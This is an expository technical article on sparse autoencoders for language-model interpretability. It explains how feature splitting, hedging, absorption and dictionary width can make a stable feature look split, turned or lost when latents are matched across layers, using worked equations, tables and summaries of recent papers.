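# How feature splitting, absorption and shrinkage distort comparisons of sparse autoencoders across layers

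## What is compared when a feature is followed from layer to layer?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small neural networks that researchers use to interpret large ones. A language model processes text as long vectors of numbers, and a single number rarely has a clear meaning. An SAE rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of those directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a topic or a particular word.

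An SAE covers one place in the model, usually the output of one layer. To follow a property through the model, researchers therefore train an SAE at each layer, or download an existing set, and look for directions at different layers that resemble each other. When no good match turns up, either the model changed the property between the two layers, or the property stayed the same and the two SAEs represent it differently. A low matching score does not distinguish between these explanations.

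### Why a direction might survive

Language models of the usual kind, transformers, cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep one running vector for each token position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (also called an MLP), which works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two updates at layer $l$ as

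$$x^{\text{mid},l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(X^{l-1}), \qquad x^{l} = x^{\text{mid},l} + \text{FFN}^l(x^{\text{mid},l}).$$

Here $x$ is the stream at one position and $X$ holds the streams of that position and all earlier ones. Both blocks only add to the stream, so the stream at layer 12 is the original token vector plus everything the blocks have added since. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. If a block at layer 5 adds the vector $3d$, where $d$ is a unit vector, the stream at layer 12 still contains that $3d$ unless some block in between adds a vector that cancels it.

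The layers also share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, provided one also rotates every matrix that interacts with it. But the same rotation applies to every layer, so layers 5 and 12 still share their axes, and a dot product between a direction at one and a direction at the other is at least meaningful.

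The architecture makes it plausible that a direction persists across layers, but this is a fairly weak reason to expect it, and persistence still has to be measured. Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads clear space in the stream by adding the negative of what it already contains. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, raises a broader objection. Adding a vector $v$ at one layer does not simply add $v$ to the state ten layers later, because the later blocks react to $v$ non-linearly and change what they add. Modern models also normalise the stream before each block, so if the stream grows while $3d$ keeps its length, the direction makes up a smaller share of the input to later blocks.

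### Features, latents and the equations of an SAE

Here, a *feature* is a property that the model itself represents. The usual working assumption is that each feature has a direction, so that an activation vector is a weighted sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on the current token. On any one token, most of the strengths are zero. A model can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions (superposition), in which case some of the directions must overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, and that SAEs are one method for estimating them. The method assumes that features are linear, one-dimensional and local to a layer, which is slightly awkward for work that follows features across layers.

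An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In the notation of Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*,

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $h$ into a much longer list $z$ of activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each activation $z_j$ by a direction $d_j$, which is column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results (plus a constant) to get the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises the loss

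$$L = \|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty $S$, which discourages the SAE from using many directions at once. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two. L0 is the average number of nonzero entries of $z$ per token.

Designs differ mainly in the function $\sigma$ and in how they enforce sparsity. The classic design combines ReLU with an L1 penalty. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $S$ is the sum of the activations, so larger activations increase the loss. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold and outputs zero below it and the full value above it. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the largest $k \times b$ values across a batch of $b$ tokens, so individual tokens can use more or fewer than $k$.

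One activation $z_j$ together with its direction $d_j$ is a *latent*. The directions of all the latents form the dictionary, and their number is the dictionary size, or width. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a latent, which is a learned component of an SAE, from a feature, which is a property of the model that a latent may capture. Much of the literature calls both "features". This causes real confusion in comparisons between layers, because "the feature disappears at layer 12" can mean either that the model stopped representing something or only that the layer-12 dictionary has no latent for it.

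### How researchers pair latents

The comparison that takes the least compute uses the decoder directions. Researchers scale every decoder column to length one, rescale the activations so that the reconstruction is unchanged, and then compute the cosine similarity $\langle d_j, d_k\rangle$ between latent $j$ at one layer and latent $k$ at the other. A value of 1 means the directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Pairs above some threshold count as a match. This requires only the weights and no text. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), which compares dictionaries of different sizes, uses this measure because it takes little compute and because the decoder direction captures what a latent contributes to the reconstruction.

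Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* that the cosine between two decoder directions does not test whether the latents fire on the same tokens, whether one affects the other, or whether their relation depends on what was already in the stream. Two earlier directions can also jointly produce a later one that resembles neither. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* that the internal organisation of the stream might change slowly over several layers, so that features with similar meanings need not have similar directions. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) object in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that the two decoders learned to reconstruct different distributions of activations, and that the comparison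 becomes less accurate as those distributions diverge.

The simple way to turn a table of cosines into pairs is to match nearest neighbours. For each latent at the later layer, Laptev and colleagues take the latent at the earlier layer with the highest cosine. Several later latents may share one predecessor, so a split can show up as one earlier latent matched to several later ones. Run in the other direction, the same rule picks only one successor for each earlier latent and hides the others. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, however distant, so the rule also needs a threshold for deciding when a latent is new. Errors in the estimated distances may also make the wrong candidate look nearest. Cao and colleagues prove a margin condition for their own distance measure. If the estimated distances can be off by as much as $\varepsilon$, the nearest candidate is certain to be the right one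 only when its true lead over the runner-up exceeds $2\varepsilon$, because its distance may be overestimated by $\varepsilon$ and the runner-up's underestimated by the same amount. The same reasoning applies to any similarity score.

A one-to-one assignment gives each latent at most one partner. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, finds the pairing that maximises total similarity over the whole dictionary. SAE Match, the method in *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), applies such an assignment to neighbouring layers. The constraint stops one latent from being matched with dozens of others, but *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) notes that some latents are not paired with their nearest neighbour because it already has a partner. If the two dictionaries are the same size, every latent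 also gets a partner whether or not a sensible one exists, and the matching cannot show a fork. One can run the assignment on encoder weights and again on decoder weights and check whether the results agree. However, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, agreement only shows that both assignments chose the same partner, which can still be a poor match.

The remaining approach ignores directions and compares when latents fire. Researchers run the same text through the model, record the activations of both SAEs and correlate them. One common form is the co-activation score

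$$\rho(j,k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_j^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_k^2]}},$$

where the averages run over tokens. Balcells and colleagues use the ordinary Pearson correlation, which subtracts the means first, along with several overlap measures that treat each latent as on or off:

- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both latents fire, divided by the number on which at least one does.
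- Sufficiency is how often the later latent fires when the earlier one does.
- Necessity is how often the earlier latent fires when the later one does.

Necessity and sufficiency are useful because they are asymmetric. If a later latent fires on a third of an earlier latent's cases and nowhere else, necessity stays at 1 while sufficiency falls to a third. A symmetric score would combine these into one number and hide the difference.

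Activation measures can compare latents that don't share a coordinate system, as long as both SAEs are run on the same text. *Towards Universality* (2024) uses one to compare latents from two different model architectures, where a decoder cosine would be meaningless. However, activation measures take more computation. The SAEs that Balcells and colleagues studied have 24,576 latents each, which makes about 600 million pairs for every two neighbouring layers. Most latents fire rarely, and a correlation based on fewer than ten joint firings may be spurious. The researcher also has to choose when a latent counts as active, and Balcells and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the latent's own maximum. A high correlation does not show that the earlier latent causes the later one to fire, because two unrelated mechanisms can respond to the same words. It also does not show that the feature kept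 the same direction, since the correlation would be perfect even if the feature moved to a perpendicular direction and stayed active on the same tokens.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that comparing latents by direction and comparing them by firing pattern can give different results, even for SAEs that reconstruct their input perfectly. For example, suppose two dictionaries each have two latents along the same direction, one firing on verbs and the other on nouns. The verb latent of one dictionary and the noun latent of the other have a cosine of 1 but never fire together. Conversely, suppose the model always adds two perpendicular directions at the same time and in equal amounts, and each dictionary has a latent for each direction. The latent for the first direction in one dictionary and the latent for the second direction in the other have a cosine of 0, but their activations are perfectly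 correlated.

### What a mismatch can mean

Researchers use scores like these to judge what happened to a feature between layer A and layer B. The feature *persisted* if it has a close match at B, *turned* if its best match is recognisable but points in a somewhat different direction, *split* if several partial matches each cover part of what it represented, and *vanished* if nothing matches. A latent at B with no counterpart at A has *newly appeared*. Other terms are also in use. Balcells and colleagues describe features that pass through, disappear, appear or specialise, while Laptev and colleagues, who also compare each latent with the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks, call features translated, processed or newborn.

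Each verdict is a claim about the model, and each rests on two dictionaries. Write $d_A$ and $d_B$ for the true directions of a feature at the two layers, and $\hat d_A$ and $\hat d_B$ for the latents that stand in for them. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so

$$\angle(\hat d_A, \hat d_B) \;\le\; \angle(\hat d_A, d_A) + \angle(d_A, d_B) + \angle(d_B, \hat d_B).$$

The measured angle is at most the sum of dictionary A's error, the true change in the model, and dictionary B's error. The researcher measures only this angle but would need to know each of the three terms. Because the errors can also cancel, the true change can be smaller or larger than the measured angle by as much as the two errors combined. Suvorikova and colleagues show that the co-activation score is also a cosine, between activation patterns instead of directions. The same inequality therefore applies to it.

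Suppose, for example, that the stream contains a direction $d$ that stands for animals and has the same strength at both layers on every token, and that the model does not change it in between. Dictionary A has one latent that points exactly along $d$ and fires whenever an animal comes up. Whether the feature appears to change between the layers then depends on how dictionary B represents $d$.

| What dictionary B contains | Decoder cosine with A's latent | Co-activation with A's latent | Likely verdict |
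|---|---|---|---|
| One latent along $d$ | 1 | 1 | persisted |
| One latent along $0.8d + 0.6e$ | 0.8 | near 1 | turned |
| Two latents along $d$, each with half the cases | 1 for each | 0.71 for each | split |
| No latent for $d$ | low | low | vanished |

In the second row, $e$ is another direction that nearly always accompanies $d$ at both layers, perpendicular to it and three quarters as strong. Dictionary A keeps the two separate, while dictionary B merges them into one latent, which reconstructs the vector almost as well with one fewer active latent. The 37-degree angle comes entirely from this merging. In the third row, dictionary B has one latent for pets and one for wild animals. If each carries half of the squared activation, each one's co-activation score with A's latent is the square root of one half. In the last row, dictionary B may have used its latents for more common features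 and left $d$ in its reconstruction error. Absorption, in which a more specific latent takes over some of a general latent's cases, can partly produce the same effect. If the two dictionaries were swapped, the feature would seem to have newly appeared instead of vanished.

The result also depends on the matching method, even when the direction doesn't change, as in the split in the third row. A cosine threshold accepts both of B's latents as perfect matches for A's latent. One-to-one assignment pairs A's latent with one of them and matches the other to an unrelated latent, so that it looks new. A co-activation threshold of 0.9 rejects both, so the researcher records one feature that vanished and two that appeared.

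Both dictionaries can also err. If A merges $d$ with a different feature $f$, perpendicular to $e$ and of the same relative strength, the two latents have a cosine of 0.64, or an angle of 50 degrees, again with no change in the model. If both dictionaries instead merge $d$ with the same $e$, the cosine is 1 and the feature is judged to have persisted. That is correct here, but the cosine would be just as high if the model had shifted some of the strength from $d$ to $e$ and dictionary B had not captured the change. A good match should therefore be doubted as much as a bad one, although researchers seldom treat it that way.

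*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* sets out four conditions under which two SAEs trained on different amounts of data from the same source should learn matching dictionaries. The SAEs must have the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights; their training objectives must converge to the same limit as the data grows; training must approach the optimum; and that optimum must be unique, apart from the order of the latents. SAEs at different layers fail the second condition because they reconstruct different activations and so have different objectives. Even if a feature is unchanged between two layers, the rest of the activations differ, so the best dictionary for the later layer may divide the feature differently.

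## How does dictionary size make one direction look split or merged?

Dictionary size is the easiest source of mismatch to isolate. Researchers can train SAEs of different widths on the same layer. Because the model's own directions are then the same for every SAE, any angle between matched latents comes from the dictionaries.

### What the extra latents do

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) first reported feature splitting, in SAEs trained on a one-layer transformer with widths from 512 latents to more than 131,000. A small dictionary had one latent for base64 text, which is binary data written as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three: one fired on letters in base64, one on digits, and one on passages that encoded ASCII characters. Anthropic researchers later found that, in a bigger model, a wide SAE had latents for individual chemical elements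 that a narrower SAE had missed altogether. So an extra latent may subdivide something the narrower dictionary already covered, or it may cover something new.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues devised a test for this called stitching. They trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. All eight had the same sparsity coefficient, and their L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so width was nearly the only thing that varied. They then added the output of one latent from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction and measured the change in squared error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacks (a *novel latent*). If it rises, the smaller SAE already represents the same content, so the sum includes it twice (a *reconstruction latent*).

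Testing every combination would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sort the larger dictionary's latents by their highest decoder cosine with any latent in the smaller one. In the GPT-2 SAEs, latents below about 0.7 tend to lower the smaller SAE's error when added to it. In the second-smallest SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents fall below that cutoff, meaning they have no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, and adding them reduces the smallest SAE's error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE have cosines of only about 0.3 with it. The smallest SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 where this latent fires, while the larger SAE's error rises only from 2.23 to 2.52.

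The reconstruction latents mostly represent information the smaller SAE already captured, but more sparsely. When Leask and colleagues replaced groups of latents in a smaller SAE with similar latents from a larger one, L0 almost always fell. The share of latents that count as reconstruction latents depends heavily on width, and between SAEs of equal width on this layer it was 94%.

The cosine cutoff that best separates novel latents from reconstruction latents varies between sets of SAEs. It was 0.4 for two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, so a latent with a cosine of 0.5 would count as novel in the GPT-2 SAEs but as a reconstruction latent in the Gemma ones. The best cutoff may also differ between layers, in which case a fixed cutoff would label too many latents as novel at some of them.

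### A split in numbers

Suppose the model has a general direction $p$ for birds and three specific directions $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ for three kinds of bird. All four are perpendicular to each other and have length one. Each bird token contains $p$ plus $r$ times one of the specific directions, so $r$ is the strength of the specific part relative to the general part.

A narrow dictionary has one latent along $p$. A wider dictionary has three latents $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$, with each $c_i$ along $p + r\,g_i$. The cosine between the parent and any child is

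$$\cos(p, c_i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}},$$

because the child has length $\sqrt{1+r^2}$ before scaling and only its $p$ part overlaps with the parent. Two children overlap with each other even less, at $1/(1+r^2)$. If one adds up $n$ children, their $p$ parts accumulate while their specific parts spread over $n$ perpendicular directions. The cosine of the sum with $p$ is therefore $1/\sqrt{1+r^2/n}$.

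| Relative strength $r$ | Parent and one child | Two children | Parent and the sum of three children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |

Suppose the narrow dictionary belongs to layer A and the wide one to layer B, and the model changes nothing between them. At $r=1$ all three children have a cosine of 0.71 with the parent, so which one a one-to-one assignment matches to $p$ depends on the training noise of the two SAEs. If it matches $c_2$, the pair passes a threshold of 0.7 and the researcher records one survivor, perhaps noting that it turned by 45 degrees. The assignment must match $c_1$ and $c_3$ to unrelated features or leave them unmatched, so the researcher records two births, even though both have exactly the same relation to $p$ as $c_2$ does.

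At $r=2$ no child passes the threshold, so one feature appears lost and three appear gained. Matching each child to its nearest parent would reveal the split at $r=1$, but would also fail at $r=2$ with the same threshold.

Firing patterns are more robust in this example. If the three kinds of bird are equally common, each child fires on a third of the parent's tokens, so its co-activation score with the parent is $\sqrt{1/3}$, or about 0.58, regardless of $r$. The summed activations of the three children have a score of 1 with the parent. Comparing groups of latents can therefore reveal a split that every pairwise comparison misses, but the researcher first has to work out which latents belong together.

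### Why the training loss rewards splitting

An SAE could avoid the split by learning $p$, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$ separately, but that would take four latents, with two active on every bird token. The three child latents reconstruct the same tokens perfectly with only one active per token, so they need less width and give a lower L0. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. If so, a split is weak evidence about whether the model itself represents the general property.

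Sparsity can favour combined latents even when they take up more of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes that each have one of three colours and one of three forms. Six latents are enough to represent the colours and forms separately, but a blue square then activates two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, it activates only one. If the blue and square directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the blue-square latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. A matching rule that allows one predecessor per latent will record one of them and miss the other. The GPT-2 dictionaries contain such cases, where one latent in a larger SAE closely resembles several in a smaller one.

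To find out how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a "meta-SAE" on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. It approximates each direction using about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents". The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, decomposes into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, space and astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the active meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right SAE latent out of five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, and replacing them with their nearest ordinary counterparts reduces accuracy only slightly.

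This is good evidence that many latents in a wide dictionary are partly combinations of directions that a narrower dictionary has separately. But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the evidence doesn't show that these latents are entirely combinations. It also doesn't show which description is closer to the model's own, because sparsity shapes the narrow dictionary too.

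Whether a split is worthwhile depends on what one wants to minimise. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose description length, the number of bits needed to communicate the latent activations. Roughly, this is at most

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits per token, where $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits per activation value. Each active latent costs $B$ bits for its strength and $\log_2 D$ bits to identify it. A wider dictionary therefore has to lower L0 enough to pay for the longer identifiers. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7-bit values, the total comes to about 1,405 bits.

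Their model of splitting has two on-off features, A and B, which occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ and together with probability $p_{AB}$. An SAE can learn one latent for each, or it can learn three latents that never fire together: A alone, B alone, and both. Splitting always lowers L0, from $p_A + p_B$ to $p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$. The description length, however, changes from

$$H(p_A) + H(p_B) \quad\text{to}\quad H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB}),$$

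where $H(q)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $q$, the average number of bits needed to report whether it happened. Suppose A and B each occur on 10% of tokens. If they are independent, they coincide on 1%, and splitting raises the cost from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. If they coincide on 8%, splitting lowers it to 0.685. So the combined latent is worthwhile for features that usually occur together and wasteful for unrelated ones, but a training loss that only counts active latents favours it in both cases.

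In a strict hierarchy, such as birds within animals, one can send the animal signal first and mention birds only when it is on. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and for all other animals. However, it has a higher L0, so ordinary sparsity training would not choose it. They also compared the description lengths of SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. The SAEs with the shortest descriptions had latents for pen strokes, while wider and sparser ones memorised something close to whole digits. It is less clear how well description length works for choosing the width of a language-model SAE.

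### Merging when the dictionary is too narrow

In practice, the narrow dictionary's latent usually wouldn't lie exactly along $p$, although the bird example assumed it did. If the three kinds of bird are equally common and every bird token contains one of them, the single direction with the lowest squared error (ignoring the SAE's constant term) is that of the average token, $p + \tfrac{r}{3}(g_1+g_2+g_3)$. At $r=1$ this is 30 degrees away from $p$.

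Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied and named this error in *Feature Hedging*. Hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features and some of the features are correlated. A latent that should represent one feature then also represents part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Their smallest model has two perpendicular features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and an SAE with one latent. Let $f_2$ occur only together with $f_1$. On 30% of inputs $f_1$ occurs alone, on 10% both occur, and otherwise neither does. If the latent has length one, uses the same direction for encoding and decoding, and points at an angle $\theta$ from $f_1$ towards $f_2$, the expected squared error is

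$$0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta).$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent represents $f_1$ perfectly, and the error is 0.10. A small turn towards $f_2$ adds very little error on inputs with $f_1$ alone, because that error grows with the square of the angle. On inputs with both features, the turn reduces the error in proportion to the angle, so some turn always lowers the total error. The error is lowest, at 0.07, when the angle is about 17 degrees. If both features occur together on 30% of inputs and $f_1$ alone on only 10%, the best angle is about 40 degrees.

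Reconstruction loss causes the mixing here, since two features approximated give a lower total error than one feature represented exactly and the other ignored. Chanin and colleagues found that an L1 penalty doesn't move the minimum. Because $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$, mixing it in does not make the latent fire on any additional input. When they trained SAEs on other versions of the model, the outcome depended on the correlation:

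- With independent features, the latent learned $f_1$ cleanly, although the SAE's constant term picked up some of $f_2$.
- With a positive but imperfect correlation, the latent mixed the two under a weak L1 penalty and separated them under a strong one.
- With a negative correlation, the latent took on a negative amount of $f_2$, and a stronger penalty did not help.

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b for 250 million tokens, added 64 latents, and trained for another 250 million. They also gave a copy without the added latents the same extra training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, the extra training should remove that part, moving the old latent's decoder along the new latent's direction. The hedging degree is the average size of this movement,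 minus the amount expected for 64 random directions.

In SAEs trained at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree was far higher at 4,096 latents and below than at larger widths. It kept falling as width increased but was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, a single latent added to an SAE with 8,192 latents learned to fire on CSS files in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used, among other things, to link web pages to CSS files. The hedging degree only detects mixing with features that the added latents learn, so it probably misses some hedging.

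At a fixed width, the hedging degree varied little between layers, which is mildly reassuring for comparing them. But even when two dictionaries hedge equally, a feature can appear to have changed direction if they mix in different neighbours. A narrower dictionary therefore doesn't solve splitting, and a wider one isn't automatically safe, because absorption tends to get worse with width.

### How many directions survive in larger dictionaries

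The base64 example might suggest that dictionaries simply get finer as they grow, so that hardly any latent of a small SAE would remain in a large one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue against this. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, with only a few active on each input. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary of size $m$ trained close to the optimum recovers every atom whose frequency $p_i$ satisfies

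$$p_i \ge C\, T(m),$$

where $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all atoms after the $m$ most common ones and $C$ is a constant. A larger dictionary leaves fewer atoms in this tail, so it should keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

To test the prediction, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. For each model, they then looked for one-to-one matches, with a cosine of at least 0.7, between the directions in the 4,096-latent SAE and those in each of the five larger sizes. The share of directions with a match in all five was 72.6% for one embedding model and 69.4% for the other.

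A cosine cutoff of 0.7 is loose enough that a child with $r=1$ would just pass, and its parent would count as a survivor even though it had split. A child that fires on only a third of its parent's cases would fail the same cutoff for correlation of activations, and by that measure 59.7% and 66.4% of latents persisted. Most of the agreement therefore seems to be real, at least for these models. It also fits with the many novel latents in GPT-2, because the share of a small dictionary that survives in a large one can be high while much of the large dictionary is new.

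Peng and colleagues also predict that a general latent lost to splitting should return once the dictionary is large enough, and found examples. In one SAE with 512 latents, a single latent fired on at least 88% of test items for each of the beginnings "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 latents, the most general latent for the letter "a" still fired on every "ah" item but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as", while more specific latents fired on most of the rest. At 131,072 latents, a general latent again fired on at least 93% of items in every group, alongside separate latents for the specific beginnings.

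The specific latents at the middle size look much like the children in the bird example. Peng and colleagues use the latents of the largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and find that the "ab" latent is roughly 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". If the two directions are close to perpendicular, $r$ is about 2.4 and the cosine with the parent is about 0.4, which would count as a loss and a birth at a threshold of 0.7.

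This pattern also depended on the number of active latents, since the dip at middle widths disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many as the largest one. That may explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, who doubt that training larger SAEs will be enough to produce a unique set of basic units. In the GPT-2 experiments, width grew 128-fold while L0 stayed near 40, so training still strongly favored combined latents in the largest dictionaries. The persistence results also come from embedding models, and Peng and colleagues name the residual stream as a natural next test, so we can't assume that the 70 percent survival rate holds between two layers of a language model.

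### Why equal width does not mean equal capacity

Using the same width at every layer removes the most obvious mismatch, but the same number of latents can be more than enough at one layer and too few at another. The recovery condition above depends on the tail $T(m)$. If layer 20 has many more rare features than layer 5, its tail is heavier, and a feature that is equally common at both layers may meet the condition at layer 5 but not at layer 20.

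Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of allocation. Let feature $i$ occur with frequency $p_i$, let the SAE devote $n_i$ latents to it, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss that remains when the feature is present. Training then amounts to minimising

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

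where $N$ is the width. If every feature is simply on or off, one latent each is enough, and the SAE covers the $N$ most common features.

Some features may instead be manifolds, or curved sets of points. A circle is the simplest case. Its points lie in a plane, so a few latents can reconstruct them. But Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs with 8 or 24 latents reached a lower loss than one with 4, because each latent covered a shorter arc. Neighbouring latents then have similar directions, so the feature looks as if it has split many times.

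An SAE may keep adding latents to a common manifold instead of using them to represent rarer features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents representing it. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features the SAE discovers grows in proportion to its width $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, doubling the width would add about 62% more features instead of 100%. In one simulation, where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

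It is unclear whether this happens in practice, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge. Their strongest evidence against it is that the tiling stops when points on the manifold also vary in strength, which is probably more realistic. The loss then levels off after about two latents per dimension of the space containing the manifold. They also found few groups of nearly parallel decoder directions in Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one they examined closely, none of those neighbours ever fired.

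Curved structure can also be consistent with atomic features. Peng and colleagues cite *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) among the work on such structure, and argue that correlated activations of ordinary features are enough to produce it. In their SAEs, small sets of latents recovered manifolds of dates and colours. A single curved family at each of two layers could still show up as four latents in one dictionary and twenty in the other.

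There is some evidence that SAEs allocate their latents differently at different depths. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) reports the share of latents whose decoder directions promote a coherent group of output words. In Gemma 2, this share was high in the first layers, lower in the middle and higher again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from almost zero in the early layers to more than 50% at the last. These shares don't measure how many features the model has at each layer. Without that number, a researcher who sees more splitting at layer 20 than at layer 5 cannot tell whether the model made finer distinctions at layer 20 or the dictionary there had more latents per feature.

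## How does absorption make a stable direction look lost or turned?

In the bird example, the wide dictionary had no latent for birds in general. A mismatch that is harder to spot can arise when a dictionary has both a general latent and more specific ones. The general latent stops firing on some of its cases because a specific latent that fires there also adds the general direction. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this feature absorption. Its main example is a latent that fires on most words starting with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. The model can still name the first letter of "short", so the model itself has not lost that information.

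### Why the sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Absorption requires a hierarchy in which one feature implies another. Let $p$ and $g$ be perpendicular unit vectors, where $p$ is the direction of the parent feature ("starts with S") and $g$ is the direction of the child ("short"). Each feature has strength one when present. Every "short" token starts with S, so an input can contain $p$ alone, $p+g$, or neither, but never $g$ alone.

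Chanin and colleagues consider a family of two-latent SAEs in which a parameter $\delta$ sets the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $p - \delta g$ | $p$ |
| Child | $g$ | $g + \delta p$ |

On an input of $p$ alone, the parent latent has activation 1, the child latent has activation 0, and the output is $p$. On $p+g$, the parent's activation is $(p-\delta g)\cdot(p+g) = 1-\delta$ and the child's is 1. The output is then

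$$(1-\delta)\,p + (g + \delta p) = p + g.$$

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$. The activations, however, sum to $2-\delta$ when both features are present, so the average L1 penalty is

$$P(\text{both})\,(2-\delta) + P(p \text{ alone}),$$

which falls as $\delta$ rises. The reconstruction error stays at zero throughout, so full absorption has the lowest loss in the family.

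The proof allows the child's decoder norm to exceed 1, which makes the sum of activations under absorption slightly too low. If the norm is fixed at 1, the child's activation rises to $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, and the sum on joint inputs falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of 1. The conclusion still holds because the sum keeps falling as $\delta$ increases to 1.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether training finds this solution. Their toy data has four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first fires on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fire independently, an SAE with four latents recovers them exactly. When the second feature fires only together with the first (still on 5% of inputs), the SAE learns full absorption. The parent latent keeps the correct decoder direction but stops firing when the child feature is present, and the child latent's decoder points along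 the sum of the two feature directions. The two independent features are unaffected. With decoders of length one, absorption lowers the average penalty for the pair from 0.30 to 0.27.

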